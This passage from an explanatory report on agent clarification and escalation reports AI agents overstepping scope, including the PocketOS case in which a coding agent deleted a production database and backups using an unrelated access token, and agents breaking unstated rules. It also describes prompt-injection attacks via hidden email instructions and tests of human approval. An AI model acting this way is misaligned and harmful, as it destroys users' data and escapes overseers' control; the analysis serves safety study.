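Training can also improve the agent itself. Matsnev cites Suri and colleagues, who raised a small model's accuracy on clarification from 36.5% to 65.2% by training it to ask better questions. Matsnev concentrates on stated uncertainty because a company that rents its model may not be able to train it.

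### Separating an unclear request from a hard decision

A single confidence score mixes two kinds of doubt. The refund agent may be unsure whether a photograph shows damage from the post or from careless use. The request is clear, and asking the customer what she wants won't help. With "refund my last order", the agent may be quite sure how to pay and have no idea which order to pay for. Matsnev's method gives each kind of doubt its own number. At every step:

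1. The model reads the goal, the current situation and the record of earlier steps, including the doubts it stated then.
2. It reasons about what to do.
3. It states its doubt about the request, from 0 (only one reading) through 0.5 (the user probably has a preference that they didn't mention) to 1 (critical details are missing), and explains the number.
4. It proposes an action.
5. It states its confidence in that action and explains that number too.
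6. If the doubt about the request is at or above a threshold, normally 0.5, the agent asks for clarification and doesn't carry out the action.
7. The harness adds everything to the record.

The model outputs its doubt before the action so that the doubt can influence the choice. For the headphones and the kettle, it might output a doubt of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.9, and the agent would ask. For the photograph, it might output a doubt of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.5, and the agent would continue, perhaps with more care. Matsnev's prompts give the threshold to the model as an instruction, but a harness could enforce the same rule in code.

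Matsnev tested the method on two sets of simulated tasks, shopping on a website and moving objects around a house, after making about half the tasks in each incomplete. A shopping request lost its colour or material, and a household request became something like "put a mug somewhere". Three measures describe how well an agent picks out the incomplete tasks:

precision = incomplete tasks on which it asked / all tasks on which it asked

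recall = incomplete tasks on which it asked / all incomplete tasks

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These are GPT-5.1's results on the household tasks:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| One confidence score, kept in the record | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Separate doubt about the request | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Averaged over five models, the separate score achieved an F1 of 0.68 on household tasks and 0.46 on shopping tasks, compared with 0.39 and 0.18 for the simplest method. But if half the tasks are incomplete, an agent that always asks has an F1 of 0.67, because its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. Accuracy is a fairer comparison here because F1 doesn't count the tasks where an agent is right not to ask. Agents using the score were right about whether to ask on 68% of household tasks, compared with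 50% for always asking, but on only 49% of shopping tasks, which is no better than chance.

Moving the threshold had opposite effects on different models. Again on the household tasks:

| Threshold | GPT-5.1: precision, recall, F1 | DeepSeek-v3.2-exp: precision, recall, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.90, 0.62, 0.74 | 0.55, 0.98, 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.94, 0.48, 0.64 | 0.59, 0.93, 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 0.99, 0.04, 0.07 | 0.80, 0.98, 0.88 |

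At a threshold of 0.75, GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking questions, while DeepSeek's model stopped asking needless ones and still found nearly every gap. Across all five models, average F1 on the household tasks was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.50 at the three thresholds, from lowest to highest, so a low threshold is the safer default for an untested model.

If the models' scores stayed the same, a higher threshold could not raise recall. But DeepSeek's recall rose from 0.93 to 0.98 between the last two rows, and another model's recall on shopping went from 0.64 to 0.83 and then to 0.49. Some of this is chance, since each figure is based on at most 100 tasks. The threshold is also part of the prompt, so changing it can change the scores the model gives.

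Matsnev also reports that average task success fell from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with the new one, and thinks the extra questions about doubt use up reasoning that the model needs for the task. With at most 2,500 runs per method, a gap of 1.6 points could be due to chance. GPT-5.1's drop from 32.1% to 19.2% on a set of realistic websites is harder to attribute to chance.

The stated confidence was too high on every set of tasks, which limits its use as a probability. It can also seem to predict failure better than it does. On the ordinary household tasks, Matsnev multiplied GPT-5.1's confidence scores together over each run, and the product predicted failures very well. Random numbers did about as well, because failed runs were longer and the product mostly reflected length.

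### Agents stop for a missing goal but not for a missing rule

Matsnev's tests removed details of what the user wanted. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) also removed rules in *AM-Bench*. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions or writing a sales report. One version was complete, and in the other six the goal, the context (which includes inputs) or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models each ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

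In the complete version of one task, the agent has to count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the ambiguous version, it has to submit "a suitable summary" of the file, and in the version with the goal missing, it gets only the file's location. The researchers scored every version against the complete instructions.

| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success | Runs with a question | Estimated success if someone had answered |
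|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | | |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

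When the instructions left out the goal, most agents left the work unfinished and broke no rules. Agents that weren't given the constraints finished as often as those with complete instructions, but they broke a rule every time they finished and hardly ever asked questions. Missing constraints are worse for a service level because a count of completed tasks would not reveal the broken rules.

The zero doesn't show that agents ignore obvious limits, though. In the published example, an agent has to find times for a meeting. The complete version forbids it to open certain private files. The version without constraints drops that ban, removes the warnings from the descriptions of the tools that open the files, and allows the agent to use any such material "that appears useful". An agent that does so fails, even though nobody told it the rule. The ambiguous version is a better guide, since it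 keeps a ban on clearly secret material and leaves the agent to work out what the ban covers. Agents still broke the rules in more than half of those runs.

The last column is an estimate, because nobody answered the agents' questions. For each run with a question, Huang and colleagues replaced the actual result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version:

estimated result = actual result, if the agent didn't ask; average result with complete instructions, if it did

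When the goal is missing, this adds about 24 points. It assumes that the user supplies all the missing information and that the agent then works as well as if it had had that information from the start. It also ignores any rules the agent broke before asking. In Pu and colleagues' tests, simulated users answered the agent's questions, but Claude Opus 4.5 improved only from 47% to 78% on tasks it could always solve with full information. Huang and colleagues' estimates are therefore probably too high for the runs in which agents asked.

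An agent may also stop without asking a question. For one pair of model and harness, the researchers examined 112 runs in which the goal was missing and the agent stopped without finishing or breaking a rule. The agent asked for information in 55 of them and stopped without asking in the other 57. The shop would have to look for these silent stops itself, because no customer will receive a question.

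A model's success with complete instructions was also a poor predictor of how well it handled incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate on the complete versions of the tasks, about 84%, but ranked fourth of five models on the incomplete versions, with 17%. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored about 82% on the complete versions and 25% on the incomplete ones.

### Guessing the target

The refund agent's typical mistake is to take the right action on the wrong order. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the equivalent mistake in software operations, where agents delete old files, restart servers and redirect traffic. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 kinds of task, most of them based on a documented incident or on how a real tool behaves. Each has 32 wordings, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The wordings combine four levels of clarity about the action,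 four levels of precision about the target, and two settings (a contained system, or a shared one where a mistake would spread).

The computer environment and the correct action stay the same across all 32 wordings. After each run, a program checks the changes in the environment against a list of what the agent was allowed to change. An agent oversteps if it changes the wrong object or does more than the task required. The researchers switched off all requests for human approval.

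The paper's best-known figure is that agents overstepped in 55.8–67.8% of runs. The abstract gives this as a share of all runs and the introduction as a share of the runs in which the agent acted. The results show that the introduction is right. Whenever an agent acts, it either succeeds safely or oversteps, so the two shares add up to the share of runs with an action. For Claude Code, overstepping as a share of those runs is

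27.0 / (21.4 + 27.0) = 55.8%

and for Codex it is 32.6 / (15.5 + 32.6) = 67.8%. As a share of all runs, overstepping ranges from 27.0% to 46.3%.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, as a share of runs with an action | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
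| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |

The DeepSeek agent had both the most safe successes and the most violations because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked. It would rank first by completed tasks.

Vagueness about the target reduced safety by far the most. When the prompt named the exact object, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest references, such as "the old one". Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the safe share from 50.9% to 29.4%. Unclear targets don't explain every violation, because even with an exact target, agents overstepped in about a third of the runs in which they acted.

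The agents acted almost as often on shared systems (64.0% of runs) as on contained ones (65.5%), even though mistakes spread further and do the most damage on shared systems. They exceeded the scope of the task in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic and 77% on infrastructure, compared with 14% to 38% elsewhere.

Agents asked more often when the target was vaguer, but not when the action was vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of three servers the user means, while a vague purpose gives it nothing specific to ask about. If they are right, the refund agent should be better at asking which order a customer means than at noticing that she wanted a replacement.

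How often an agent asks for clarification depends on both its model and its harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in both harnesses it was tested in, but Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex has a built-in way to ask. Huang and colleagues found a wider gap with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which asked in 47% of incomplete tasks in the NullClaw harness and 3% in OpenClaw. When they excluded NullClaw, the models differed more than the harnesses did. A company that changes its agent's model or harness should measure again how often the agent asks.

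### The PocketOS deletion

In 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings and payments for car rental firms. According to the founder's account, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, removed the database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider Railway. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, and found a credential that didn't match. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for managing web domains and didn't know it also allowed deletions.

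Ji and colleagues read the incident as a case of missing scope, in which the user meant the staging environment but nothing in the instruction enforced that. The agent also lacked context about what the volume contained and which systems the token could reach, so missing scope is only part of the explanation. TechRepublic also reports that the agent's instructions forbade destructive or irreversible commands unless someone asked for them, so a detector that looked for gaps in the instructions might have found nothing wrong.

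Asking would have helped only if the agent had first checked what was on the volume and included that in the question. Crane didn't know that Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the data, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. If the agent had just asked whether it could delete a faulty staging volume, he might well have agreed. When Crane later asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. A model can write such a list about any mistake once someone points it out, so the list is poor evidence of what the agent considered beforehand.

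At first the newest usable backup was three months old, and rental firms lost every reservation made after it. Railway later recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway's website had always allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since given program-sent deletions the same 48 hours. The delay protects customers even when an agent detects no ambiguity.

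### How artificial gaps differ from real ones

All four studies deliberately create gaps, mostly by removing information from a clear task. The researchers therefore know what is missing and which question would recover it, but the tests are less like real work.

Deleting words from an instruction can make it obvious that something is missing. One of Pu and colleagues' tasks is to horizontally centre the values in a spreadsheet. The shortened version reads "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which nobody would write and which is odd enough to serve as a warning. When the researchers used vague words instead, one agent's success rate on the office tasks was 19%, compared with 30% after deletion. They suggest that agents guess confidently at the meaning of a phrase like "the file", but notice more easily when a detail is missing altogether. Customers who write "my last order" are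 being vague in the same way, so tests based on deletion may make agents look more alert to ambiguity than they are.

The missing detail may also not matter to the user. Matsnev counts a request for a shirt within a price limit as incomplete once the colour is removed, but some shoppers would take any colour. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, was right about when to ask on only 21% of the shopping tasks, because it mostly asked about the complete requests. Perhaps no product exactly matched the long list of requirements in a complete request, while the shorter, incomplete request looked easy to satisfy. If so, the model's questions were more sensible than its low score suggests.

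Pu and colleagues deliberately leave out requests with several valid readings, such as one about "my last order". Their simulated user always knows the answer and replies at once, whereas a real customer may reply two days later or answer a different question.

The biggest difference is probably how common the gaps are. On the household tasks, GPT-5.1 found 15 of 31 incomplete tasks and raised one false alarm among 39 complete ones, which gives a precision of 0.94. If only 5% of the shop's 10,000 requests were ambiguous, an agent with the same rates would ask for clarification on about 242 of the 500 ambiguous requests and about 244 of the 9,500 clear ones, so about half its questions would be needless. A second false alarm in the test would have doubled the estimated number of needless questions.

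Matsnev calls for tests that use naturally occurring ambiguity. The shop could make one from its own records by giving a random sample of past requests to two employees, who each decide what to pay without consulting the other or the customer. If they choose different orders or amounts because of the customer's wording, the request is ambiguous. The test would miss requests that both employees misread in the same way, so the shop should add cases in which a customer wrote back to say she had meant something else.

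## When should an agent hand a task to a person?

Even when a request is clear, the agent may be unsure what to decide, as with the photograph that might show damage from careless use. The shop must then either let the agent act on a doubtful decision or pay an employee to decide.

### The cost rule

Let p be the agent's chance of being right, L the cost of an error, H the cost of having a person decide instead, and e the share of such cases that the person gets wrong. The expected costs are

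acting: (1 − p) × L

escalating: H + e × L

Escalating is cheaper when H + eL < (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p < 1 − e − H/L

Suppose the shop now sells expensive electronics, so a wrong refund costs 200 euros instead of the earlier average of 25. A review takes ten minutes at 48 euros an hour, which comes to 8 euros, and employees get 2% of reviewed cases wrong. The threshold is then 1 − 0.02 − 8/200 = 94%, so the agent should escalate any request it has less than a 94% chance of getting right.

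At 25 euros per error, the threshold would be only 66%. A badly worded reply costs the shop 2 euros, which makes the threshold negative, so the agent should never escalate over wording. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey, gives the general condition that declining to decide must cost more than a correct decision and less than a wrong one.

C. K. Chow studied this rule in 1957 for machines that recognise characters, and described the general relation between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970), Hellman and Raviv summarise the rule as rejecting an item when the probability of its most likely class is below a threshold, which is determined by how harmful errors are relative to rejections. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*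 (2020) points out that the machine only needs to know which side of the threshold the probability is on, so the refund agent can act without knowing whether its chance of being right is 95% or 99%.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same formula for a small model that can pass its work to a stronger one, and adds two corrections for a decision made partway through a run. The remaining work costs money, which raises the threshold, but another step may resolve the doubt, which is a reason to continue. Looking up an order costs the refund agent almost nothing, so it should do that before handing off the task.

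### The trade between coverage and errors

Coverage is the share of tasks that the agent finishes without escalation. Suppose the agent drafts a decision on all 10,000 requests in a month, and its chance of being right is 99.5% on 6,000 of them, 97% on 2,800, 92% on 300, 85% on 500 and 60% on 400. Without escalation, it would make 373 errors.

| Escalate below | Requests escalated | Coverage | Agent's errors (share of what it finishes) | Reviewers' errors | Cost of errors and reviews |
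|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 100% | 373 (3.7%) | 0 | 74,600 euros |
| 70% | 400 | 96% | 213 (2.2%) | 8 | 47,400 euros |
| 90% | 900 | 91% | 138 (1.5%) | 18 | 38,400 euros |
| 94% | 1,200 | 88% | 114 (1.3%) | 24 | 37,200 euros |
| 98% | 4,000 | 60% | 30 (0.5%) | 80 | 54,000 euros |
| Always | 10,000 | 0% | 0 | 200 | 120,000 euros |

A threshold of 94% is the cheapest, as the formula predicts. Escalating everything would produce more errors than a threshold of 98%, because employees make mistakes on 2% of the easiest requests, while the agent makes them on 0.5%. Real employees probably make fewer mistakes on easy requests. If so, the shop should measure e separately for those requests.

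Some escalation is unavoidable if the agent errs more often than the target allows. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share that any method must withhold:

minimum share escalated = (current error rate − target) / (1 − target)

To cut the error rate on requests the agent finishes from 3.73% to 1%, the shop must escalate at least 2.8% of requests, or 276 a month. This minimum assumes the agent would have got every escalated request wrong. If the shop chooses requests using realistic confidence estimates, the error rate is still 1.3% even with 1,200 escalations a month.

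### How bad confidence spoils the rule

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that a constant bias in an agent's confidence shifts its effective threshold by the same amount, and that a larger bias costs more. If the refund agent overstates its chance of being right by 4 points, it escalates only when the true chance is below 90%, which costs the shop an extra 1,200 euros a month. If it overstates that chance by 24 points, the effective threshold falls to 70%, the extra cost rises to 10,200 euros, and the month's 221 errors exceed the budget of 200. The shop can correct for a constant bias by comparing the agent's stated confidence with reviewed results and adjusting the threshold.

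When the bias varies between kinds of request, one threshold isn't enough. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying satellite and aerial images, shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The shop could use a higher threshold for damage claims if the agent is overconfident about photographs.

Changing the threshold can't make up for confidence scores that poorly separate correct answers from errors. If an agent reported its average accuracy, 96.3%, as its confidence on every request, a 94% threshold would send no requests to a person, and all 373 errors would go through.

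Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured what discrimination is worth on 750 questions about hospital patients' records. They calculate the reliability of agent and reviewers together as

reliability = coverage × accuracy on accepted cases + (1 − coverage) × reviewers' success rate

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but Sonnet 5's confidence separated its successes from its failures better (0.68 against 0.60). To show that the whole system reached 76%, Sonnet 5 needed people to review 29.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 needed 39.2%. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would succeed 90% of the time instead of having people review the cases. This assumption also meant that no system in the study could exceed 90%, however good the agent.

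In the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different confidence values, which left few thresholds to choose from, and the only one that met the target sent every case to a person. Thresholds that worked well on the data used to choose them often failed on new cases. Only 46% of thresholds chosen without a safety margin passed a statistical test on new cases, compared with 95% of those chosen with a margin of five percentage points.

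Letting the model decide when to escalate is risky because models differ widely in how readily they do it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals, along with a hint about how accurate a prediction would be, and estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. That accuracy ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models, so those two tended to escalate even when the hint suggested near certainty. Larger models didn't consistently escalate more readily than smaller ones from the same family.

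The researchers then told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% the right threshold. With this information and more reasoning, it made the right choice in 87% of cases, up from 65%. A small model fine-tuned to do the calculation was right almost every time when the prompt supplied the accuracy, but only about 84% of the time when it didn't. All these models are now old or small, but the comparison suggests that the harness should do the calculation, which takes one line of code, and that the hard part is estimating p.

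### Learning to defer

The cost rule above uses a single error rate for all reviewers and cases, but employees may judge photographs better than the agent and apply a long policy less accurately. Learning to defer means training a system on past cases to predict when a person would do better. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) traces early versions to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020). These versions train the predictor and the deferral rule together. Later methods leave a finished model unchanged and learn only when to overrule it, which suits a shop that rents its model.

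Mozannar and Sontag's method for deciding when to hand a task to a person approaches the best possible rule as the data grow. This guarantee requires past cases that resemble future ones, each with the right answer and a person's decision.

A live service rarely has such a complete record, because the shop learns the right answer only for the cases it escalates. If the agent looks reliable at 90% confidence after a few lucky cases, the system stops escalating those requests and the shop never discovers the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy at each confidence level, so the system escalates more while it has little evidence. They prove that the extra loss from having to learn these accuracies grows at worst roughly with the square root of the number of requests, so four times as many requests would about double it. The proof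 assumes that reviewers are always right and that accuracy at each confidence level stays the same. They tested the method on mathematics and medical questions, which don't involve an agent's tools. A shop that already has experts check a random sample of finished requests gets some of the missing answers from those checks.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control starts from a permitted error rate, α, and finds a threshold that respects it. The shop labels n past requests and counts how many wrong decisions the agent would have carried out at each confidence threshold. It then picks the lowest threshold for which

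(wrong decisions carried out + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 1,000 labelled requests and a limit of 1%, the threshold may let through up to nine wrong decisions. The chance that the next request ends in an unescalated error is then at most 1%, averaged over the samples the shop might have drawn. This holds even if the confidence scores aren't calibrated, though bad scores lead to more escalations.

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the labelled requests and the new one would make no statistical difference. A new refund policy or a new model breaks this assumption. In Kotte's tests on tasks such as extracting names from text, thresholds set on one dataset missed the target on 14 of 16 transfers to another. The limit also can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of labelled requests, so the shop would need at least 9,999 of them to certify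 its limit of 0.01% on unauthorised changes.

A related method gives the agent a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) describes a system by Dou and colleagues that accepts an answer only if it is the only one in the set. If the set for "refund my last order" contained both the headphones and the kettle, the agent would not issue a refund.

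Tests on agents show how an average can hide the worst errors. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks in which text that an agent reads, such as an email, contains hidden instructions. The study checked each field of the agent's tool calls, such as the amount or the recipient's account. Fields that decide where an action goes made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% limit on errors across all fields could allow about 8% of these destination fields to be wrong. In one test, a method with a 10% overall limit kept total violations to 2.9% but let through every attacked destination field.

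Setting a separate 1% limit for these fields kept violations between 0% and 0.3%. But the agents scored only 9% to 15% for useful work, even though the detector in this comparison had access to the attacker's text, which a real detector would not have. Passwords and other credentials appeared too rarely to certify the 1% limit for them.

Stricter versions guarantee that the limit holds with, say, 90% probability for the sample drawn, and they need more data. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested one in a simulation of agents' actions. With 40,000 labelled runs, the method could not certify an average harm score below 0.014, although the true score at that setting was 0.0035. The test used one action from each run because actions within a run depend on one another.

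### When there aren't enough reviewers

At the 94% threshold, the shop escalates 1,200 requests a month. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes 1,200 × 10 / 60 = 200 hours. If employees have only 150 hours, they can review 900 requests, leaving 300 unreviewed.

| What gives | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Waiting time | The backlog grows by 300 cases a month. After three months, a new case waits a month. |
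| Threshold | The agent decides the 300 requests on which it is right 92% of the time. The shop gets 18 more errors and loses 1,200 euros a month after saving on reviews. |
| Time per review | Each case gets 7.5 minutes. This produces fewer errors than a lower threshold only if reviewers' error rate stays below 3.5%. |
| Staff budget | The shop pays for 50 more hours, which is worthwhile up to 72 euros an hour. |

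If nobody decides what to compromise on, tasks wait longer by default. Lowering the threshold is better here because total errors rise only from 138 to 156, within the budget of 200.

Saketos and colleagues make the threshold depend on the backlog by including the delay an escalation causes for later cases in its cost. If that delay costs 5 euros, the shop's threshold falls to 1 − 0.02 − 13/200 = 91.5%, and the agent handles the 300 marginal requests itself. When the queue is short, the threshold rises again. In their tests, taking the queue into account made a difference only when experts couldn't keep up, but then the difference was large.

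The shop should also plan for fewer than 900 escalations. Requests arrive unevenly, and a team with no spare hours can't clear the backlog from a busy Monday. The random expert checks that measure the agent's accuracy also take hours, and a manager under pressure may be tempted to cut these checks first.

### Confidence triggers and fixed triggers

A fixed trigger escalates a request because of what it contains or what has happened, whatever the agent's confidence.

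| Trigger | Refund example | Reason for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of money | A claim above 400 euros | One error is expensive | Easy large claims take up reviewers' time |
| Irreversible action | A payment to a new bank account | The shop can't get the money back | Most such requests may be honest |
| Legal or safety content | A kettle caught fire | The shop may have duties beyond the refund | Software has to recognise the content |
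| Customer's request | "Let me speak to a person" | The customer doesn't want the agent's decision | The agent might have answered sooner |
| Repeated tool failure | The payment system rejects the same instruction three times | Another attempt is unlikely to help | The fault may clear by itself |

A money limit applies the cost rule with a fixed confidence. If the agent is right on 96% of large claims, employees are wrong on 2%, and a review costs 8 euros, escalation saves money when (1 − 0.96 − 0.02) × L exceeds 8 euros, which happens when L is above 400 euros. If the agent were as accurate as the employees, cost alone would not justify a review at any amount. A company might still want a review so that a named person is responsible.

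Fixed triggers are easy to enforce in the harness and still work when the agent is confidently wrong. A trigger that counts failures is harder to set well than one that checks an amount. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) tested a rule that handed a task back after the system had repeated the same choice a set number of times. On unfamiliar tasks, the gain was 0.036 with a limit of two repetitions, 0.023 with three, almost zero with four and slightly negative with five. For long tasks, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a relative limit, such as no improvement during the last 20% of the allotted steps, because a fixed count stops long tasks too early and short ones too late.

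Zhang and colleagues compared ways of choosing which actions to check. Their simulation had 120,000 test actions in each of 20 repetitions, and every method used the same amount of computing on checks. A run counted as harmful if it included at least one failed action with serious consequences.

| Basis for choosing | Harmful runs | Average harm | Actions sent for human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
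| Chance of failure | 14.8% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Consequence of failure | 4.4% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Chance × consequence | 5.8% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
| CASEL, which also weighs the cost of each check | 7.0% | 0.123 | 8.7% |

Using confidence alone did worst because it treats an uncertain search the same as an uncertain payment. CASEL needed about 30% fewer approvals for similar average harm. Much of its advantage came from matching the check to the action, such as trying reversible changes in a test copy. When only ordinary verification was available, the share of harmful runs rose to 15.5%. The simulation can rank the methods only under the researchers' assumptions about how well each check works, including that human approval removes 96% of failures.

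### Asking, seeking approval and handing over

Once a trigger fires, the agent needs to involve the right person in the right way.

| Response | When it fits | Refund example | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the requester | Only the customer knows the answer | "Do you mean the headphones or the kettle?" | Continues with her answer |
| Seek approval | The decision is ready, but the agent lacks authority or confidence | "Refund 450 euros for order 812 to the original card?" | Pays or declines as instructed |
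| Hand over the task | The case needs judgement or tools that the agent doesn't have | A burnt kitchen and a threat to sue | Stops work on the case |

An agent can use Matsnev's separate score for doubt about the request to decide whether to ask the customer. CASEL makes the same distinction, seeking clarification of ambiguous requests before it compares any costs.

Approval changes the cost rule, because the employee checks a proposal instead of deciding afresh. If she misses a share m of the agent's errors, approval is worthwhile when

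p < 1 − H / ((1 − m) × L)

Suppose approval takes two minutes and costs 1.60 euros, and she misses 20% of errors. The threshold is then 1 − 1.60/(0.8 × 200) = 99%, so quick approvals can cover many more requests than full reviews. If she misses 80%, the threshold falls to 96%. The formula leaves out correct proposals that she wrongly rejects, and its result depends heavily on how often people catch errors.

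### Service levels for escalation

Escalation is a service too, and the shop can set targets for it. The targets below are invented.

| Service level | How to measure it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Share of needed escalations made | Needed cases in the queue, divided by those plus the ones the agent wrongly kept | 100% for fixed triggers, 70% for the agent's errors |
| Share of escalations that were needed | Cases where the reviewer finds a good reason for the escalation, divided by all escalations | 75% |
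| Waiting time | Time from entering the queue to a person's decision | 95% within one working day |
| Completeness of the handover | Handovers that an employee can settle without repeating the agent's work | 95% |

To measure the first of these, the harness should record what the agent would have decided before it escalates. At the 94% threshold, 259 of the agent's 373 would-be errors reach a person, or 69%. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) gives the formula for the rest:

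errors that nobody flags = share of wrong outputs × (1 − detection rate)

For the shop, that is 3.73% × 31%, or about 114 requests a month. The shop can find these errors only by checking a random sample of the requests the agent kept.

An agent can be right to escalate requests even if most of them would not have ended in an error. Of the 1,200 escalated requests, 259, or 22%, would have ended in an error, and at these costs a review pays for itself whenever the agent has more than a 6% chance of being wrong. Escalating only the 400 most doubtful requests would raise that share to 40% but cost 10,200 euros more. The reviewer should therefore judge whether the agent had a good reason for doubt at the time, not whether its decision turned out to be wrong.

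Before release, the shop can test both shares with pairs of tasks, as *AgentAbstain* (2026) does. In one version the agent should act, and in the other a small change means it should stop. For instance, a claim might include the required photograph in the first version and lack it in the second. An agent that always escalates would fail half of these tests.

A complete handover includes the customer's message, the order, the relevant policy clause, the agent's proposed decision and its reason for doubt. It must also list every action the agent has taken, or the employee may refund the customer a second time.

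The shop also has to decide what happens if nobody responds in time. For payments, the safe default is to hold the money, tell the customer that a person will decide, and alert a second employee. If the harness treated silence as approval, it would make the payments the agent was least sure about.

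## Do people catch the errors that reach them?

Escalating a wrong decision helps only if the person who receives it corrects it. Suppose that 500 of the refund agent's 10,000 decisions in a month are wrong, that the agent escalates 300 of them, and that reviewers correct 240 of the 300. The 200 errors that the agent kept reach customers, and so do the 60 that reviewers approved:

errors that reach customers = 500 × (1 − 0.60 × 0.80) = 260

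That is 2.6% of all requests, so the shop misses its 98% objective. If the agent escalates 60% of its errors, reviewers would have to correct every escalated error to bring the total down to the 200 that the objective allows. If reviewers correct only 80% of escalated errors, the agent would have to escalate 75% of its errors. This calculation also leaves out correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. If the queue also held 900 correct decisions and reviewers overturned 2% of them, another 18 customers would get a wrong result.

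The shop's random checks can show how many errors the agent doesn't send to reviewers. The reviewers' 80% catch rate is harder to measure because the shop's records show the same approval whether the proposal was good or the reviewer missed an error.

### What a high approval rate can mean

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

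Such a rate could mean that nearly all the proposals were good or that users weren't reading them. The share of proposals that people reject is

rejection rate = share of bad proposals × share of these rejected + share of good proposals × share of these rejected

Three very different reviewers can all reject 3%:

| Reviewer | Bad proposals | Bad ones rejected | Good ones rejected | Rejection rate |
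|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a good agent | 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| Inattentive, with a poor agent | 15% | 20% | 0% | 3% |
| Rejects at random | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

A planted-error test measures how many errors reviewers catch by slipping in proposals known to be wrong and counting how many they reject. In Anthropic's test, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a mock environment, and partway through each session one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

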